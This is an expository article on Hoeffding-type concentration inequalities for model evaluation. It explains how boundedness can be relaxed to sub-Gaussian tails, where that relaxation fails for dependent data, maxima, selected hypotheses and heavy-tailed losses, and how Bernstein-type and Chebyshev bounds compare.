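# When Hoeffding-type concentration bounds fail for unbounded losses

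## What a concentration bound promises and which assumptions it uses

A concentration inequality is an upper bound on the probability that a random quantity lands far from its expected value. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers apply such inequalities mostly to averages. For example, they might score how badly a model does on each of n test cases, then ask how far the mean score could be from its value over an endless supply of similar cases. The standard inequality for this is Hoeffding's, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. It applies to independent quantities that always stay within a fixed interval, and it shows that the probability of a large discrepancy falls exponentially as n grows.

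Many losses used in practice are unbounded. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) notes that the usual regression losses (squared error, absolute error, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) have no upper limit. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, is also unbounded. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The common remedy is to assume that very large losses are extremely rare instead of impossible, which is valid for some bounds but not others.

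### Losses, risks and margins

A hypothesis is a prediction rule, and its loss is the error it makes on one data point. For example, the hypothesis might be "always heads" for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If five tosses give heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, the losses are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The empirical risk is the average loss over the sample, here 0.4. The risk is the expected loss on a new data point, here 0.3. In practice an evaluator can compute the empirical risk but wants to know the risk.

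The confidence parameter δ is the probability with which a stated bound may fail. For losses between 0 and 1, independent data points, and one hypothesis that the evaluator fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|risk − empirical risk| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.043. If a hundred evaluators each drew their own 1,000 cases, on average at most five of them would get an empirical risk further than 0.043 from the risk. The probability is over the draw of the test set. The risk is a fixed number, although textbooks usually write the bound as if it were a statement about the risk.

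Halving the margin in this formula takes four times as many cases, and a margin of 0.01 at δ = 5% needs 18,445 of them. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million only widens the margin at n = 1,000 from 0.043 to 0.085. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes only a finite variance, gives 0.071 at 5% but 15.8 at one in a million, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The exponential bound is therefore most useful when δ must be tiny, as it must be when many bounds have to hold at the same time.

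The margin also scales with the width of the interval. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A missed fire costs the full 3,000,000, a false alarm costs the 2,000 of calling out the fire brigade, and a correct prediction costs nothing. This loss is bounded, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, but after 1,000 cases the margin is still about 129,000 kroner, which is too wide to be useful.

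Two data points are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, as with two separate coin tosses. Tests of language models often break this condition because evaluators ask a model the same question several times and count each answer as a new data point. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, standard errors that account for these repeats can be more than three times those evaluators typically report. A standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a factor of three means that 9,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

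The generalization gap is a hypothesis's risk minus its empirical risk on the data used to choose it. Seldin gives the example of a learner who must predict, from a student's identity number, whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees 100 random draws from 200 students and may assign "even" or "odd" to each number freely. Some assignment fits every student seen, so the empirical risk is zero. The learner can only guess for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total, so the risk averages at least 0.25. Hoeffding's one-sided margin for a single hypothesis is 0.12 when n = 100 and δ = 0.05. The losses are bounded and the draws are independent, but the gap averages at least twice this margin because the learner chose the hypothesis after looking at the data.

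A function is Lipschitz when its output changes by at most a constant times the distance its input moves. Absolute error is Lipschitz in the prediction with constant 1, so moving a forecast by two degrees changes the loss by at most two. Squared error is not Lipschitz, because one more degree of error adds 1 to the loss of a perfect forecast and 21 to the loss of a forecast already off by ten degrees. For a function of many inputs, the constant depends on how distance is measured. If 100 losses all rise by 1, their average rises by 1, while the input moves 100 in l1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) and 10 in Euclidean distance. The average of 100 losses has Lipschitz constant 0.01 in l1 distance and 0.1 in Euclidean distance. The maximum of the same losses has constant 1 in both.

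### Four classes of tail

The moment generating function (MGF) is the usual way to measure the tail of a loss, the part of its distribution that covers very large values. The MGF of a variable X is the expected value of exp(λX) as a function of the number λ. For example, a Rademacher variable, which equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, has an MGF of (e + 1/e)/2, or about 1.54, at λ = 1. The exponential gives large values so much weight that the MGF is finite only if they are rare enough.

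A bounded variable always stays within some fixed interval. A variable is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, after subtracting its mean, its MGF is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ. This bound is the MGF of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so a sub-Gaussian variable's tails fall at least as fast as those of a bell curve. The random sign is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. At λ = 1, for example, its MGF is 1.54 and the bound is 1.65. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that σ is not, in general, the standard deviation.

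Sub-exponential variables have tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−ct) for some positive c, but their MGF may be finite only for λ near zero. Bandeira and colleagues give the example of the square of a standard normal variable, whose MGF is infinite for λ ≥ 1/2. For a heavy-tailed variable, such as one with a power-law distribution, the MGF is infinite for every positive λ.

The table gives the probabilities that a draw exceeds 5 and 10 in absolute value, for one distribution from each class, all with scale 1.

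| Class | Example | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | random sign, ±1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-Gaussian | normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Sub-exponential | exponential, mean 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy-tailed | Pareto, with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

The exponential and Pareto variables look nearly alike at 5, with about 6,700 exponential values and 8,000 Pareto values beyond that point in a million draws of each. Beyond 10, the counts are 45 and 1,000. Beyond 50, the Pareto variable still produces about eight values per million, and the exponential practically none. A moderate sample can therefore fail to show which class a loss belongs to, and anyone who assumes a loss is sub-Gaussian is usually relying on knowledge of how the data arise.

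The same data can also yield losses in different classes. If a forecast's error follows a normal distribution, its absolute error is sub-Gaussian, its squared error is sub-exponential, and the fourth power of the error is heavy-tailed.

Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian, and every sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential. However, part of the probability literature uses "subexponential" for tails heavier than exponential, which is almost the opposite meaning. Authors also measure sub-Gaussian tails in different units, so constants from papers that use different units have to be converted before they can be compared. Many use the sub-Gaussian norm, or ψ₂ norm, which is the smallest K for which the expected value of exp(X²/K²) is at most 2. For variables with mean zero, the ratio of this norm to the best σ stays between two fixed positive constants but depends on the distribution. The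 random sign and the standard normal variable both have σ = 1, but their norms are about 1.20 and 1.63.

### What sub-Gaussian tails can replace

For sums and averages the relaxation is a theorem. If n losses are independent and each is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−nε² / (2σ²)).

By Hoeffding's lemma, a loss between 0 and 1 is always sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, and substituting that value into the formula gives Hoeffding's inequality. Normally distributed losses are unbounded, but with σ = 1 they get a margin of 0.086 at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Textbooks and surveys extend the inequality this way. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024), for example, introduces sub-Gaussian variables because the classical inequality fails for unbounded ones, and then extends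 it to sums of independent sub-Gaussian variables. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial on bounds for randomized predictors, describes sub-Gaussian losses as "almost" bounded and notes that the resulting theorem covers only some unbounded losses.

Boundedness can be relaxed to sub-Gaussian tails for sums of independent losses. But replacing "bounded" with "sub-Gaussian" can make other theorems about bounded losses false, for reasons that depend on the setting.

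When losses are dependent, a loss that never exceeds 1 still won't exceed 1, whatever came before it. A sub-Gaussian condition on a loss's own distribution (a marginal condition) doesn't give the same kind of guarantee, because it averages over all possible histories, and after some of them the next loss may spread far more widely. A martingale difference sequence, in which every variable has expected value zero given the earlier ones, obeys a Hoeffding-type bound if its terms are bounded or if each term is sub-Gaussian, with a fixed parameter, given everything that came before it (a conditional condition), but a marginal sub-Gaussian condition is not enough.

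An average divides every loss by n, so one extreme value barely moves it, while a maximum takes that value in full. For independent bounded variables, concentration bounds hold for maxima and other convex Lipschitz statistics. A sub-Gaussian tail allows rare values whose size grows slowly with n, and these are enough to make those bounds fail. Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, prove a weaker bound for general statistics. Its condition concerns how the statistic fluctuates when one variable is random and the others are fixed at their least favourable values. For a sum, those fixed values don't affect the fluctuation, which is one reason sums are so well behaved.

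When a hypothesis is learned from data, the analysis involves the losses of a whole class at once. If every hypothesis has losses between 0 and 1, the worst loss across the class on any data point is also at most 1. If each hypothesis only has sub-Gaussian losses, the worst loss over an infinite class can have a much heavier tail, or be infinite on every data point. For a finite class with a common σ, boundedness can still be relaxed to sub-Gaussianity, with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For infinite classes, whether this works depends on the type of bound and on which distribution the sub-Gaussian condition describes.

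The bounds above are two-sided or limit how far a statistic can overshoot. Often, though, an evaluator only needs to know that the risk is not far above the empirical risk. This is much easier to guarantee for non-negative losses, because they cannot fall far below their mean. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) gives such a bound for whole classes of non-negative losses and independent data. The bound has the same dependence on δ as the classical result for bounded losses. Instead of bounded losses, it requires a uniform bound on their second moments (the expected values of their squares), a condition that some heavy-tailed losses meet.

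### Four checks on a bound

Someone who has to prove a Hoeffding-type bound for unbounded losses, or to judge one, can examine its assumptions in this order.

1. The tail of the loss. To which of the four classes does it belong, and does one parameter σ serve for all the data points? Sub-Gaussian losses pass. Sub-exponential ones keep the same kind of bound for small deviations and get a weaker one for large deviations. Heavy-tailed losses lose the two-sided exponential bound for the plain average.
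2. The dependence between losses. Are the data points independent? If they are not, does the tail condition hold for each loss given everything before it, or only for each loss taken alone?
3. The form of the statistic. Is it an average, or a maximum, a norm or some other function of the losses? If the argument rests on a Lipschitz property, in which distance does the property hold?
4. The choice of the hypothesis. Did someone fix it before seeing the data, or choose it with their help? The label on the data settles nothing. Seldin's example is an evaluator who tries a nearest-neighbour classifier and then a neural network on the same test set and keeps the network because it scored better. The evaluator has now used the test set for selection, and the network's score on it is a biased estimate of its risk.

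## Proving the bound for one fixed hypothesis and independent data

Suppose an evaluator fixes a hypothesis and then draws n independent data points from the population on which people will use it. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the losses on those points, all between a and b, and let R be the risk. The centred losses Xᵢ = Zᵢ − R have mean zero, and their sum S = X₁ + … + Xₙ is n times the difference between the empirical risk and the risk. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that S is at least nε, for a margin ε that the evaluator picks in advance.

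Because the hypothesis is fixed, the loss Zᵢ depends only on the i-th data point, so independent data points give independent losses, each with expected value R. If the evaluator had used the sample to pick the hypothesis, every loss would depend on all n data points through that choice. The losses could then be dependent, their expected value could differ from R, and no later step in the proof would correct for this.

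Seldin compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition based on one trial shot each. An archer who hits the bull's-eye once in a hundred shots is a poor choice, but among a hundred such archers the chance that at least one hits it in the trial is 63%. The same happens with classifiers that guess at random and so have a risk of 0.5. On 1,000 test cases, one such classifier has about a 0.36% chance of an empirical risk of 0.457 or lower, while the best of a hundred independent ones does so about 30% of the time.

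### From a tail probability to a product of MGFs

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative variable Y can be large: P(Y ≥ y) is at most E[Y]/y. The proof applies it to exp(λS), where λ is any positive number. Because the exponential function is increasing, S ≥ nε happens exactly when exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε), so

P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λS)].

This holds for any random variable, but if the MGF of S is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite too, so the proof stops here for heavy-tailed losses.

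The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Therefore

E[exp(λS)] = E[exp(λX₁)] × … × E[exp(λXₙ)].

Steinke and Ullman (2017), in *Subgaussian Tail Bounds via Stability Arguments*, attribute the MGF's convenience to this factoring, which reduces a problem about n variables to a problem about one. The equation can be badly wrong when the variables are dependent. For 1,000 Rademacher variables and λ = 0.1, the product of the individual MGFs is about 147. This equals the MGF of the sum if the variables are independent, but if they are all copies of a single random sign, the MGF of the sum is about 10⁴³.

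The proof needs slightly less than full independence. It is enough that the moment generating function of the sum is at most the product of the individual moment generating functions. *Quantifying Dependence Between Random Vectors* (2026) states Hoeffding's inequality for sub-independent variables, which may depend on one another as long as their sum has the distribution it would have under independence.

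Next comes Hoeffding's lemma. If a variable has expected value zero and stays within an interval of width b − a, its MGF is at most exp(λ²(b−a)²/8) for every λ. Subtracting R from a loss shifts its interval without changing the width, so the lemma covers each Xᵢ and gives

P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp( −λnε + nλ²(b−a)²/8 ).

The left-hand side doesn't involve λ, so the prover may pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The exponent is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ = 4ε/(b−a)², where it equals −2nε²/(b−a)². For losses between 0 and 1 the best choice is λ = 4ε, which is also the value that Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, derives for variables that only take the values 0 and 1. The same argument applied to −X₁, …, −Xₙ limits the probability of an equally large deviation downwards. Adding the two probabilities gives the inequality:

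P( |empirical risk − risk| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε²/(b−a)² ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin, ε = (b−a)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For losses between 0 and 1 with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043. Reducing it to 0.01 at the same δ takes 18,445 cases.

With ε = 0.043, the best λ is 0.172. The event S ≥ 42.9 is the same as exp(λS) ≥ 1,600, and the expected value of exp(λS) is at most 40. Markov's inequality therefore bounds the probability on each side by 40/1,600, or 2.5%. Other values of λ give valid but weaker bounds, such as 4.8% at λ = 0.1 and 19.5% at λ = 0.3. From λ = 0.344 upwards, the bound is 1 or more and therefore uninformative. The optimal λ depends only on ε and the range, which the evaluator knows beforehand. Tuning λ to the observed losses would break the proof, because this use of Markov's inequality requires a λ that doesn't vary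 with the sample.

Losses can also have different ranges. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Rigollet and Hütter, 2023) proves a version in which the i-th variable lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, and the exponent becomes −2n²ε² divided by the sum of the squared widths. Suppose 990 of 1,000 losses have range 1 and ten have range 10. The margin at δ = 0.05 is then 0.061, compared with 0.43 if the largest range is used for every loss.

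### Proving the lemma by tilting

Rigollet and Hütter prove the lemma by looking at the logarithm of the MGF, ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λX)]. At λ = 0 this function is zero, and its slope there is E[X], which is also zero. How fast it grows therefore depends entirely on its second derivative:

ψ″(λ) = E[X² exp(λX)] / E[exp(λX)] − ( E[X exp(λX)] / E[exp(λX)] )².

This expression is the variance of a tilted version of X, which has the same possible values as X but different probabilities. Tilting multiplies the probability of each value x by exp(λx), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Positive λ shifts probability towards larger values. For example, a loss that equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.09. Tilting it with λ = 2 raises the probability of a 1 to 0.45 and the variance to 0.248. At λ = ln 9, about 2.2, both values are equally likely and the variance is 0.25.

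Any variable on the interval [a, b], tilted or not, has variance at most (b−a)²/4. The mean minimizes the expected squared distance to the variable, so the variance is at most the expected squared distance to the midpoint, and every point of the interval lies within (b−a)/2 of the midpoint. Since ψ″(λ) is the variance of the tilted variable, ψ″(λ) ≤ (b−a)²/4 for every λ. Integrating twice from zero gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b−a)²/8, which proves the lemma.

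The proof uses boundedness only to bound the tilted variance. A bound on the variance of X itself wouldn't be enough, as the example of the rare loss shows. For an unbounded variable, the tilted variance may have no upper bound. Tilting an exponential variable with mean 1 produces another exponential variable, with variance 1/(1−λ)², which is 4 at λ = 0.5, 100 at λ = 0.9 and tends to infinity as λ approaches 1. A normal variable is also unbounded, but tilting shifts its mean and leaves its variance at σ², so its ψ is exactly λ²σ²/2.

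Bandeira and colleagues use a different argument for variables with |X| ≤ a. Between −a and a, the curve exp(λx) lies below the straight line that joins its values at those two points, so the expected value of exp(λX) is at most the average of exp(λa) and exp(−λa), which is at most exp(λ²a²/2). The interval from −a to a has width 2a, so the constant agrees with the lemma's. Losses between 0 and 1 do satisfy |Xᵢ| ≤ 1, but using a = 1 for them treats the range as 2, which doubles the margin to 0.086 and quadruples the sample needed for a given precision.

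The table lists the steps with the assumption that each one uses.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Treat the losses as independent variables with expected value R | The evaluator fixed the hypothesis before seeing the data |
| Apply Markov's inequality to exp(λS) | None, but an infinite MGF makes the result empty |
| Factor the MGF of S into n separate MGFs | The data points are independent |
| Replace each factor by exp(λ²(b−a)²/8) | Each loss stays between a and b |
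| Pick the best λ | None, as long as λ doesn't depend on the sample |

The first and third rows work together, since independent data points give independent losses only for a fixed hypothesis.

Steinke and Ullman prove the bound without the MGF. They take m independent copies of the sum and bound the expected value of the largest one by picking a copy at random, with probabilities that favour large sums. Because every term lies between 0 and 1, replacing the i-th term in all the copies changes each selection probability by at most a fixed factor. Independence lets them swap those terms for fresh ones without changing the joint distribution. The resulting tail bound again falls exponentially in ε²n, although they don't work out the constant. This proof uses boundedness to limit how much one data point can affect the selection, and a sub-Gaussian condition on each loss does not obviously give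 the same limit.

### Replacing the lemma with a sub-Gaussian condition

In the proof through MGFs, the range of the losses appears in one row of the table, and what the proof takes from that row is an upper bound on E[exp(λXᵢ)]. A sub-Gaussian condition with parameter σ supplies such a bound directly, as exp(λ²σ²/2). Everything before that point stays as it was, and the inequality becomes

P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp( −λnε + nλ²σ²/2 ).

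The exponent is smallest at λ = ε/σ², where it equals −nε²/(2σ²). Since the sub-Gaussian condition covers negative λ as well, the lower tail obeys the same bound, and

P( |empirical risk − risk| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −nε²/(2σ²) ).

This is the general Hoeffding inequality for independent sub-Gaussian losses. Losses bounded in [a, b] are the special case σ = (b−a)/2. The proof extends to unbounded sub-Gaussian losses because it used boundedness only to show that the losses are sub-Gaussian.

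The margin is now σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). With σ = 1, it is twice the margin for losses between 0 and 1, where σ = 1/2. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.086 instead of 0.043. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 73,778 cases instead of 18,445.

Both versions have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) first proves that a bounded variable with mean zero is sub-Gaussian and then derives Hoeffding's inequality from it. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) covers independent sub-Gaussian variables directly, in Lean's shared mathematical library. Its definition of "sub-Gaussian" also includes variables that satisfy the condition given earlier events, and this conditional form leads to Azuma's inequality for dependent losses.

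The MGF bounds of independent sub-Gaussian variables multiply, so their exponents add, and the squared parameter of a sum is the sum of the squared parameters. For a weighted average of losses, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the margin is therefore σ√(2 ln(2/δ) · Σwᵢ²), and 1/Σwᵢ² is the effective sample size. If one data point out of 1,000 carries half the total weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4. For losses between 0 and 1, the margin then grows from 0.043 with equal weights to 0.68.

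The σ in the general inequality must be the σ of the MGF condition. People often check a tail condition instead, for example that P(X > t) and P(X < −t) are both at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Rigollet and Hütter show that for a variable with mean zero, this implies an MGF of at most exp(4σ²λ²). The exponent has a factor of 4 where the MGF condition has 1/2, so the MGF parameter could be as large as √8 σ, or 2.83σ. If only a tail check supports σ = 1, the margin this result guarantees at n = 1,000 is 0.243 instead of 0.086.

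### Where the constant is sharp

No constant smaller than 1/8 would make the lemma true for all bounded variables. A Rademacher variable has range 2, so the lemma bounds its MGF by exp(λ²/2), while the true MGF is (exp(λ) + exp(−λ))/2. For small λ both are about 1 + λ²/2, and Rigollet and Hütter note that no smaller multiple of λ² in the exponent would work. The same comparison near λ = 0 shows that σ² can never be smaller than the variance. A Rademacher variable has variance 1, which equals (b−a)²/4, so the lemma gives the smallest possible σ² for a variable that takes each end of its range with probability 1/2.

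Even in this most favourable case, the final inequality overestimates the probability, because Markov's inequality does. For the random guesser above, the probability of an empirical risk of 0.457 or lower was 0.36%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.5%. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a large x is close to exp(−x²/2) divided by x√(2π). For a fair coin, Hoeffding's bound at x standard deviations from the mean is exp(−x²/2) without the divisor, which is about 6.8 at x = 2.72. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), the inequalities remained unimproved until *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities* (Talagrand, 1995) added factors of this kind to two of them.

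The effect on the margin is modest. A normal approximation for 1,000 fair coin tosses gives a 95% half-width of 0.031, so Hoeffding's 0.043 is 39% wider and requires nearly twice as much data for the same precision. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the excess is only 10%. For normally distributed losses with σ = 1, the excess at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is also 39%, since the exact half-width is 0.062 and the general inequality gives 0.086.

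### What the bound wastes when the variance is small

Hoeffding's inequality is much looser when the losses vary far less than their range allows. Bandeira and colleagues give the example of a variable that equals −1 or 1 with probability p/2 each and is otherwise 0. Its variance is p, but Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for every p. With p = 0.01, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for the average is 0.086, although the standard deviation of the average is only 0.0032. Chebyshev's inequality, usually the weaker of the two, gives a margin of 0.014.

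Part of this waste comes from using the range where a smaller σ would be valid. For a loss that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the smallest valid parameter has a known formula,

σ² = (1 − 2p) / (2 ln((1−p)/p)),

with σ² = 1/4 at p = 1/2. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) traces its history: Kearns and Saul stated it in 1998 with a sketch of a proof, Berend and Kontorovich proved it in full in 2013, and the matching tail bound was already in Hoeffding's 1963 paper. The resulting Kearns–Saul inequality applies to any independent losses with known ranges and means. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) notes that it improves on Hoeffding's inequality unless every mean sits at the midpoint of its range.

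The table compares the margins for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The last column is 1.96 standard deviations of the empirical risk, roughly the margin an exact calculation would give.

| Risk p | Hoeffding | Kearns–Saul | 1.96 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.006 |

At p = 0.01, even the best possible σ gives a margin more than four times too wide. The smallest valid σ² there is 0.107, while the variance is 0.0099. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that for most of the standard bounded distributions, the smallest valid σ² equals the variance exactly when the distribution is symmetric. Symmetry does not guarantee this in general, since the variable with values −1, 0 and 1 is symmetric, but at p = 0.01 its smallest valid σ is about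 0.31, three times its standard deviation.

The remaining gap arises because a sub-Gaussian condition must hold for every λ, while the proof uses only one. Near λ = 4.6, tilting raises the probability of an error from 0.01 to one half, and the tilted variance reaches 0.25. At λ = 0.172, the value that gives the margin of 0.043, the tilted variance is still about 0.012. Hoeffding's lemma replaces this with 0.25, and any single σ that works for all λ is also too large at λ = 0.172.

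A bound can avoid this by controlling the MGF only for the λ it needs. Gerbessiotis gives the version for losses of 0 and 1, where the probability that the empirical risk of a hypothesis with true risk p reaches p + ε is at most exp(−n·D). Here D is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between coins with heads probabilities p + ε and p. Solving the corresponding lower-tail bound for p gives an upper bound on the true risk. For a hypothesis that makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, an empirical risk of 0.01, this upper bound is about 0.021 with a 2.5% chance of failure, compared with about 0.053 from Hoeffding's inequality. Bernstein's inequality achieves a similar gain by including the variance in the exponent.

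## Checking the tail of the loss

The general Hoeffding inequality covers only sub-Gaussian losses. Squared error is not sub-Gaussian even when the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, although a slightly weaker inequality still holds. With heavier tails, the proof fails and the sample mean becomes unreliable.

### Squared error and Bernstein's inequality

Suppose the error Y of a forecast follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the squared error Y² has risk 1. Its MGF is

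E[exp(λY²)] = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(λy² − y²/2) dy.

For λ < 1/2 the exponent is −(1 − 2λ)y²/2, so the integrand is a bell curve and the MGF equals 1/√(1 − 2λ). At λ = 1/2 the two terms in the exponent cancel, and the integral is infinite for all λ ≥ 1/2. No σ can satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition, which requires a finite MGF for every λ.

The square of any sub-Gaussian error Y is sub-exponential. If K is the sub-Gaussian norm of Y, then E[exp(Y²/K²)] ≤ 2, so the MGF of Y² is finite at λ = 1/K². The sub-exponential norm of a variable X is the smallest L for which E[exp(|X|/L)] ≤ 2, so the sub-exponential norm of Y² is K². For a standard normal Y, K is about 1.63 and K² is 8/3. Maurer and Pontil note that products of two sub-Gaussian variables are also sub-exponential.

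The Hoeffding proof needs only a small change. Suppose the MGF of each centred loss is at most exp(λ²ν²/2), but only for λ between −1/b and 1/b. The exponent to minimize is still −λnε + nλ²ν²/2, and its minimum is still at λ = ε/ν². If ε is at most ν²/b, this λ is allowed and the proof continues as before. For a larger ε the best allowed value is λ = 1/b, and the exponent there is at most −nε/(2b). The result is a form of Bernstein's inequality for independent losses:

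P( |empirical risk − risk| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −nε²/(2ν²) ) if ε ≤ ν²/b,

P( |empirical risk − risk| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −nε/(2b) ) if ε > ν²/b.

Small deviations fall in a Gaussian range, where the bound is the same as for a sub-Gaussian loss with σ = ν. Large deviations fall in an exponential range, where the exponent is linear in ε instead of quadratic.

For the squared error above, ν = 2 and b = 4 are valid, and the Gaussian and exponential ranges meet at ε = 1. With n = 1,000 the margin is 0.17 at δ = 0.05 and 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Both are well inside the Gaussian range, so the sub-exponential tail does not widen the margin. With n = 20 the bound on the tail probability at ε = 1 is still 0.16, so any smaller δ falls in the exponential range. The margin is then 1.5 at δ = 0.05 and 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The exact margin at 10⁻⁶ is about 2.3, so Bernstein's inequality gives too wide a margin at this sample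 size, and a normal approximation, which would give 1.5, is too narrow. Maurer and Pontil show that once n is at least ln(1/δ), a single square-root formula with a larger constant covers both ranges.

The classical version of Bernstein's inequality is for bounded losses. If the centred losses have standard deviation s and never exceed M in absolute value, the bound is

2 exp( −nε² / (2s² + 2Mε/3) ).

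The range M now matters only through the term Mε, which is small when ε is small. For the variable in the previous section that equals −1 or 1 with total probability 0.01 and is otherwise 0, the margin at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is 0.0099, compared with 0.086 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.014 from Chebyshev's. Maurer and Pontil prove a similar bound for unbounded losses. The Gaussian part of their bound depends on ordinary moments, such as the fourth, and the sub-exponential norm appears only in the term for large deviations.

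### When the MGF is infinite

If y is a standard normal error, y⁴ has an infinite MGF for every positive λ, because λy⁴ grows faster than the y²/2 in the exponent of the normal density. The Hoeffding proof therefore fails, because Markov's inequality gives an infinite bound.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies such variables by a parameter θ. A variable is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if P(|X| ≥ t) is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some K. Sub-Gaussian variables have θ = 2 and sub-exponential variables have θ = 1. When θ is below 1, as for the fourth power of a normal error (θ = 1/2), the MGF may be infinite. The expected maximum of n draws grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ). For n = 1,000, this is 2.6 at θ = 2, 6.9 at θ = 1 and 48 at θ = 1/2. Power-law losses have heavier tails than any sub-Weibull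 variable.

A large sum of normal variables usually comes from many moderately large terms, while a large sum of heavy-tailed variables, such as Pareto variables, usually comes from one huge term. For example, two independent draws could sum to 10 because both exceed 5 or because at least one exceeds 10. For standard normal variables, the first case has probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the second 1.5 × 10⁻²³. For the Pareto variable with P(X > x) = 1/x³, the probabilities are 0.00006 and 0.002. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) calls this dominance by one term the principle of the single big jump and mentions insurance and finance as fields where it matters.

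Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, describe when each mechanism takes over. They start from a 1979 result by Nagaev for independent, centred variables with a power-law tail and slightly more than a finite variance. If s is the standard deviation, the probability that the sum exceeds x is close to

P(N > x/(s√n)) + n · P(X > x),

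where N is a standard normal variable. The first term describes the collective effect of all the variables and the second is the chance that one of them exceeds x alone. The table applies the formula to the average of 1,000 Pareto draws, which have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87.

| Average exceeds its mean by | Normal term | Single-draw term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4 × 10⁻² | 7.3 × 10⁻³ |
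| 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.0 | below 10⁻²⁹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The normal approximation is reasonable for margins up to a little below 0.1, so an evaluator who only works at δ = 0.05 might never notice the tail. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the margin is about 1.0, but the normal approximation gives 0.13. In the tail, dividing δ by 1,000 multiplies the margin by about ten, whereas for a sub-Gaussian loss the margin grows only as the square root of log(1/δ).

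### How far the sample mean can miss

An infinite MGF rules out only proofs that need the MGF to be finite. Chebyshev's inequality still holds for any loss with finite standard deviation s, and gives a margin of s/√(nδ). One might hope that a better proof would replace 1/δ with log(1/δ).

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, showed that Chebyshev's margin for the sample mean is nearly the best possible when only the variance is known. For a given n and margin η, his example is a variable that equals nη or −nη with probability s²/(2n²η²) each and is otherwise 0. It has mean 0 and standard deviation s. The probability that exactly one of the n draws is non-zero is close to s²/(nη²), and the average is then off by exactly η. Setting that probability equal to δ gives η = s/√(nδ), up to a factor close to 1, which is Chebyshev's margin.

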